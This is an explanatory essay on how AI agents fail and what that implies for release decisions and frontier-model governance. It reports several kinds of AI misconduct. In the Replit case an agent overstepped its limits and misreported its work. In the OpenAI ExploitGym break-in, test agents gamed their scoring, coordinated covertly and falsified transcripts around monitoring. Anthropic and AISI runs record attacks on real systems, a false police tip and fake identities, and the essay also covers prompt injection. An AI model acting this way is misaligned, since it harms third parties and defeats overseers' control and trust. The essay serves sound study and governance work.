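# What failures of AI agents imply for release decisions and the governance of frontier models

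## What an AI agent is and what it means to release one

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment system or a programming environment, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. A chatbot produces text that a person can use or ignore, whereas an agent can itself send an email, change a database record or run code. Most widely used agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A decision by one of these companies to release or hold back a model therefore affects many products besides its own.

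Agents make mistakes, and some do damage. That affects whether a company should release an agent widely and what a regulator should require first. Both questions depend on how agents work and what releasing one involves.

### The loop

An agent works by repetition. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a page of documentation for people who build agents, describes the cycle: call the model, check whether its output asks for a tool, run the tool if it does, call the model again with the result, and repeat until the model produces a final response. The model only ever produces output, usually text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that output into deeds. (To say that a model "reads" or "chooses" is shorthand for computation, as Staufer and colleagues point out about their own wording.)

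In its guide to building agents, Anthropic distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool runs next, so nobody can inspect a complete list of the steps beforehand.

Tools differ in the damage they can do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* distinguishes data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which do things such as update a record or send a message. The guide mentions a refund agent in passing, and refunds are a convenient example for tracing the loop.

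Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her headphones arrived broken and she wants a refund. On the first pass, the model receives the shop's instructions, a list of tools and the customer's message, and it outputs a request to look up her orders. The lookup changes no records and returns two pairs of headphones, one at $40 and one at $400. On the second pass, the model picks the wrong pair and outputs a request to refund $400. The mistake is only text until the surrounding software passes the request to the payment system and $400 leaves the shop's account. On the third pass, the model's input includes a notice that the refund succeeded, and the agent emails the customer to confirm it.

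If the same model had been advising a clerk, the clerk might have noticed the price. Here nothing in the loop raises an alarm, because the wrong payment still went through successfully, and every later pass treats it as settled. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions and sent communications among the irreversible actions, and this run contains one of each. The shop can ask for the money back, but it would have to negotiate with a customer who holds a written confirmation. It would have been easier to intervene between the model's request and the tool's execution, when software could have refused the amount or asked an employee.

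Irreversible steps seem to be a small share of what agents do at present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through the company's public interface, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The estimate warrants some caution because Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can test and review work before it takes effect. The share would probably be higher among agents that handle refunds.

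### Degrees of release

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it, can let the model out by degrees.

| Degree | Who can use the agent | What the developer can still do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | Its own researchers, in closed test environments | Stop the run, retrain or discard the model |
| Internal deployment | Its own employees, for real work | Withdraw the model inside the company |
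| Limited access | Selected customers or testers | Cut off or narrow their access |
| Broad release | The public, or business customers generally | Restrict the service, which disrupts everyone who relies on it |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nothing that binds the copies already out |

In a staged release, a developer gives an agent to larger groups, or gives the agent wider powers, in steps, and decides at each step whether to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment) with a safety review before a model advances. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on monitoring and on alignment,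 the match between what the model does and what people intend.

The early stages carry risks for outsiders too. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press account of the same post, reports that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model can also escape a research environment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Postponing broad release would not have prevented this break-in.

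Developers also decide on releases model by model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The next day it presented always-on agents called Dots and released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). "Release should wait" can therefore mean delaying one model while the company's agent business continues, or delaying agents in general, which is a far larger demand.

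Publishing a model's weights is the one step a developer cannot undo, whereas a company that keeps the weights and sells access can at least switch the service off. *Frontier AI regulation*, a paper OpenAI published in July 2023, lists the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading as one reason frontier AI poses a distinct problem for regulators.

### What the agent can touch, and what it may do unasked

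The degree of release determines who can use an agent, but not what the agent can do. An agent that can only read a calendar, even if it is available to millions of people, may be less dangerous than one that can alter prescriptions in a single hospital.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, split this second dimension into the set of tools an agent has and its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has few powers and high autonomy, while one that has a browser, a terminal and a file system but stops to ask for feedback has many powers and lower autonomy. They grade autonomy in five levels by the user's role, from operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who watches.

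Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the model is capable of. The refund agent supports this, since the same model could draft a refund for a clerk, propose one and wait for approval, or pay it without asking. Staufer and colleagues placed existing chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene during a task. Business agents often had close human involvement during configuration and then ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change.

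Designers only partly determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product jointly produce that autonomy. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, its coding agent, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and the median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic later announced a different default for most plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Under the new default, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, screens each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An agent can therefore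 become more autonomous after its release without any change of model, and a test of the product under the old default does not automatically cover the new one.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an organisation authorises an agent to do from what the agent is technically able to do. This distinction matters for both blame and safety. From here on, "permissions" means the systems, data and actions that the agent can technically use, whether or not it is authorised to use them. If the shop's written instructions limit refunds to $100 but the agent's payment credentials work for any amount, its permissions allow refunds that it is not authorised to make.

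### Three kinds of failure

The $400 refund is an **ordinary error**. The agent was doing the right task and acting within its authority, but got it wrong. In Anthropic's coding example, an agent mistakes a shared resource for one used only for testing.

**Overreach** is action beyond the scope that the user or operator authorised. Suppose the shop's agent runs into the $100 limit and issues four refunds of $100 to satisfy the customer. The total is correct, but the agent has broken the rule. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model posted its benchmark results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private. Overreach was also among the stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying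 within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets friction. The new model had improved on laziness. The two goals conflict because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but some obstacles are put there deliberately to limit what the agent does.

Anthropic's list of threats distinguishes an overeager agent from a misaligned one that pursues a goal of its own, and the company wrote that it did not see the latter in practice. The word "overreach" covers both, because readers often cannot tell them apart from a log of actions. Anthropic's defence blocks the action whatever the cause.

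The third kind is **manipulation by an outsider** through text that the agent reads, called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines it as untrusted text that enters an AI system and is meant to override its instructions. A fraudster could write in the refund form that management has approved repayment of every order since January. The model receives both the shop's rules and the fraudster's sentence as text through the same channel, and may act on the wrong one. Staufer and colleagues cite security researchers who found in 2025 that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could execute the contents of a malicious web page as commands. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about this than about accidental damage.

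A developer can test an agent on a thousand typical refunds and learn something useful about its ordinary errors. The developer will learn little about manipulation from those tests, because an attacker searches for a wording that works and then reuses it. The tests may also miss overreach if none of them puts a barrier between the agent and its goal. Broad release makes the attacker's search easier because it gives everyone a copy of the agent to practise on.

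### Who decides, and what each can know

The developer decides whether and how far to release an agent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The developer knows the model's training, test results and behaviour inside the company better than anyone else, but it knows much less about what customers build. Anthropic reported that it could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity, and could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through.

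The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and grants it access to systems; in the example, the shop. It sets the permissions and knows what a wrong refund costs, but it cannot look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer fully sees the other's contribution. What the deployer learns about safety is mostly what suppliers publish, and that is thin. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact in the index, 135 had no public information, and 25 of the 30 agents came with no published results of internal safety tests. (The index counted public documents only, so a blank may hide a test that the company kept to itself.)

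A regulator decides what the law's general terms require of the other two, but it starts with the least direct knowledge. Much of its information comes from documents that developers write about themselves, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Independent assessors can help fill gaps in the regulator's knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from within, under an arrangement OpenAI set up itself.

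### From failure to delay

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

Failures by AI agents do not by themselves show that broad release should wait. A failure shows only that failure is possible, so this disputed argument about reliability needs several further premises to be true.

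To justify delaying a release, the failures would have to be evidence about the version being released. Some of the most alarming ones involved unreleased models with their guardrails removed for testing. A failure caused by a tendency of the model may recur in the released version, but one caused by a badly sealed test environment is much less likely to. Severe failures, those whose harm is large or cannot be undone, would also have to be frequent or grave enough to outweigh the agent's benefits, and judging this from a list of incidents requires some idea of how many tasks went well. Finally, narrower remedies would have to be inadequate. A payment system that caps each customer's total refunds at $100, for example, prevents both the mistaken $400 refund and the attempt to evade the limit by splitting a refund into four parts, and the shop can adopt it without anyone delaying a model.

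Finally, the delay would have to change the agents, the tests or the law, and this condition is the hardest to judge. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in releasing agents, argues that tests before deployment cannot fully show how an agent will behave, because its behaviour depends partly on its users. If that is right, a developer that waits for complete evidence before allowing any outside use will wait indefinitely. Anyone arguing for delay would then have to specify which smaller release would supply the missing evidence and who would bear the risk.

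## How agents have failed, in use and in testing

Some accounts of agent failures come from customers who lost data or money to an agent they were using. Others come from developers and evaluators whose agents did damage during training or testing, sometimes to organisations that had nothing to do with the test. A failure in a product is direct evidence about something people can already use, but basing a release decision on a failure in a test takes more argument.

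### Failures in products

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose customers write and host software in the browser. The agent could run commands on the production database, which held the live records. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies, and then told him that a rollback would not restore the data. He tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

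The false statement may have been the more dangerous part, because a customer who trusted it would have given up on data that could be recovered.

Five months earlier, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, had asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, only to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator had access to his account at the grocery service Instacart, which had a saved payment card, and it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Whether the order could be reversed mattered little for such a small sum, but it would have mattered more for a plane ticket.

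The third case is disputed. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. When the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that an engineer's role had wider access than it should have, and that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage. Amazon also described a much smaller event, an interruption in one region to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. After restoring the service, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

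Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, so the dispute is largely over what to call the cause. If the cause was the engineer's access, it was up to the deployer to fix it, and holding back a model would have changed nothing. If the cause was an agent that treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix a problem, every customer who gives the agent similar access faces the same fault. Amazon built, used and sells Kiro, so it has an obvious interest in blaming the engineer's access, though that explanation may still be right.

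OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers and connect it to their accounts. In February 2026, an agent built on it submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project reserved such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. It had its own GitHub account and blog, and could post without anyone's approval. Its owner later said anonymously that they had told the agent to contribute to scientific software but had not ordered the post, although its standing instructions included one not to back down. This account rests on the owner's word. The agent published an apology, but copies of the post and news stories about it were already in circulation.

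Gardhouse and Oueslati also describe a case in which an outside attacker manipulated an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. When the agent opened the page on a user's behalf, it collected the user's login credentials and sent them to an external server. Changing the password afterward would not undo anything the attacker had already done with it.

In most of these cases, someone had given the agent access that the task did not need. Searching for eggs does not require a saved payment card, and a coding session during a freeze does not require permission to delete live records.

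### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It is probably the largest agent incident described publicly. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The model was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

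The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents joined the message board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack.

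Most of the participants were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Some were impossible because the flaw named in the task did not allow an attack, which the test's designers had not realised. Within hours the agents had worked out the expected answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. The agents gained nothing from the break-in, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

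The agents plainly overreached, since they acknowledged the boundary in their own notes. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. Another paused because its instructions covered the test target but not Hugging Face, and a third then posted an order to proceed, with a six-minute deadline. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. A test of a single agent would have missed all this, because no agent could have achieved alone what the group did.

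The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and what OpenAI calls limited private data. OpenAI's own timeline describes more serious access than this summary does, including administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

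Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

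OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, during training, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board. But the people who led that response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one. The break-in is therefore evidence about OpenAI's internal communication as much as about its model.

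The failures involved a commercial OpenAI model as well as the unreleased one. Agents running on the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. These agents had reduced safeguards and were not mainly responsible for the break-in.

OpenAI then went back through its records and on 25 September disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gathered and distributed information beyond what anyone had asked of them. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also reports a claim by Transluce, an AI evaluator, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe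 i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish news report, mentions break-ins at government sites in Australia as well as the United States.

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face was therefore not the only case. The number of organisations notified is a poor measure of harm, because it does not distinguish a break-in from an agent pressing a button it should not have pressed.

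### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Across six runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The exercises were mock break-ins in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

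Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. A real company had the same name as the fictional target, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later summary, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, which the model had not identified when it published the package, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database. An internal research model carried out the other break-in. It scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

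In July Anthropic regarded these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a defect in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and had behaved accordingly. By September the company had changed its mind. It had also found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

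The change of mind came from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its targets were real, the model wrote more about possible harm but attacked about as readily as before, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The research model had looked best in July because it stopped on its own, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, because clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

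Anthropic now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is understandably cautious about applying those figures to the real world, because the exercise was simulated.

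The episode also gives reason to be cautious about first accounts of incidents. Anthropic published its July explanation within a week of finding the break-ins and based it on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The company now says it should not have relied so heavily on those statements.

### A false tip and twenty visa applications

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and it left the name and contact fields blank (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

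Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. But it had not expressly ruled out submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, and a sensible person arguably would have needed no further rule, but the submission could also be called an ordinary error under a badly drafted instruction. Anderson quotes Anthropic's label for most of the behaviour in its October report, "persistence", meaning working around a restriction when a model cannot complete its task. The label fits the homicide tip rather badly, since nothing seems to have been stopping the model from completing its task.

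The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay of more than two months unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Anthropic also notified the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. TVN24 reports that the department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* adds that the applications were incomplete.

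These forms did very little harm compared with the break-ins, but they may be better evidence about products. Models in the cybersecurity tests were told to attack something, which few customers ask for. Browser agents routinely visit web pages and fill in forms, and Haiku 4.5 is available to customers.

### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it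 noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look insoluble within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told.

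Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. The other five models had 44 runs between them and took no such actions. These percentages are not reliable estimates of failure rates because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that it had left on GitHub. A handful of runs under one unusual set of conditions can show that a behaviour is possible and that one model is more prone to it than another, but not how large the difference is.

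### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 19 to 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | September |
| False homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |
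| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Late September | October |
| AISI's 19 actions | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | By September |

AISI was quickest to notice a problem, but even its alert came from general network security, not from anyone watching the test. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. It told the affected organisations about its first three cases within days of finding them, so nearly all the delay came before it found them.

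The people affected mostly noticed nothing either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic. Ordinary defences still limited the damage without anyone knowing that an AI agent was responsible. A spam filter caught the tip, and the software repository's security system removed the malicious package.

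### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a longer list of mostly smaller events. In June 2026, before any of the July events, it contained 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case on how far the agent knowingly overreached and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five cases involved both knowing overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely.

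METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The July break-in weakens that conclusion. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the agents involved contained passages the agents had successfully falsified. The falsifications were small, and METR still reconstructed what had happened, but monitoring can no longer depend on such records being complete.

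The catalogue is a collection of examples, not a representative sample. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing those that seemed most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Two came from companies that wished to remain anonymous. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new model, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more cases because it described more of them in enough detail for METR to include, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

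METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reaches broader conclusions than the catalogue alone would support. METR writes that agents given hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. The later incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI fit this pattern quite well, since the agents took serious actions to obtain a test score or a hidden flag.

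### What the record leaves out

Almost no reports of product failures include the number of tasks that went well. Nobody outside Replit knows how many sessions its agent completed for each database it deleted. Anthropic's estimate of the share of tool calls that are irreversible roughly indicates how often agents could do lasting harm, but not how often they do.

Test failures have better counts, but the counts are hard to use. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs in its first search, about 0.004%. The rates differ by a factor of roughly 2,000, and the models' behaviour cannot explain much of that, since Mythos 5 features in both. All of AISI's runs had live internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run that might have had it. A rate like this is informative only if the denominator is the number of runs in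 which the agent had both an opportunity and a reason to misbehave, and neither organisation has published that number.

Which failures become public also depends on whether companies search for them. Anthropic found its fourth case by accident, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. The search was a serious effort and its result is somewhat reassuring, although Claude was reviewing models from its own family. A company that never searches has nothing to report and will look safer as a result. None of the 24 public cases in METR's catalogue came from Google or Meta. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. News coverage skews the record in the other direction, because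 newspapers have little reason to report on agents that do their jobs or make minor mistakes.

Outside investigators depend on the company they investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the days around the break-in, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days on the premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that the text notes any redactions important to the conclusions. There was too much material for people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR also admits that, when deciding how to draft the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in again.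 It stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour, but OpenAI could have refused the investigation.

The cybersecurity incidents happened with reduced safeguards, which is the strongest reason not to assume that products would fail in the same way. Anthropic checked afterwards which of its protections would have stopped its three main cases. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards on incidents it already understood, and in each of them a model was plainly attacking something. The tests provide much less information about failures that look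 like normal work, such as a deletion during a code freeze or a form sent to the police.

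## Four views of what the failures imply

People who accept the same record of failures recommend very different policies. Some would keep releasing agents in stages and fix problems as they appear. Others care less about release and would control what each agent can access. Among stricter critics, some would make developers prove that an agent is safe before outsiders can use it, and others would limit how much agents do unsupervised and slow the development of more capable models.

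A Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze. A supporter of staged release would point out that Replit responded by announcing it would separate development databases from production ones. A supporter of controls on use would ask why the agent was able to delete live records. Someone who wants proof of safety before release would object that Replit should have discovered the fault before a customer did. Someone who wants to limit autonomy would say that a person should approve each command before an agent runs it on live records.

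Few people hold only one of these positions. OpenAI has adopted parts of three, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for both proof before release and slower development.

### Release in stages and learn

OpenAI has released models in stages since 2019, when it was unsure whether GPT-2, a model that could write coherent text, would help people write phishing emails. It released several versions gradually, saw no significant misuse, and then published the full weights. In 2020 it withheld the weights of the more capable GPT-3 and sold access instead. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency that sales helped pay for research, and that it wanted to be able to change people's access because it could not predict what they would build.

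The case for releasing models gradually depends on how AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two views. In the first, AI jumps suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so developers can learn little about the dangerous model from today's models and should treat even weak ones with great caution. In the second, which OpenAI now accepts, each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and developers learn from one model's failures how to make the next one safer. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt.

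For the argument to work, important failures must appear only in use, early harms must be small enough to repair, and developers must notice and fix failures.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its employees' monitored use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. It kept trying at obstacles where previous models gave up, and sometimes it worked around the controls that had blocked it. Single steps could look harmless, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss what the sequence would lead to.

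OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The comparison is rough because a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access.

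OpenAI probably could not have written those tests without first letting someone use the model. But the episode supports limited release much better than broad release, because the users were employees and OpenAI could withdraw the model without cutting off any customers.

Even this small release had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. The model went against its instructions and posted its results on GitHub as a submission to a public contest, and they included a faster way to train small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. This leak did no obvious harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to undo.

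Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's principles when they came out, arguing that they favour releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is slightly unfair, because the principles also say that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might confine it to a restricted environment, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had made. Brundage still seems right about the default, because a policy of learning from deployment favours deploying when nobody can show either danger or safety.

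The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, has a more basic objection. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, the obvious course is to wait until someone knows how to avoid that. Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. A defender of staged release would presumably answer that danger grows gradually, so milder failures of the same kind will come first.

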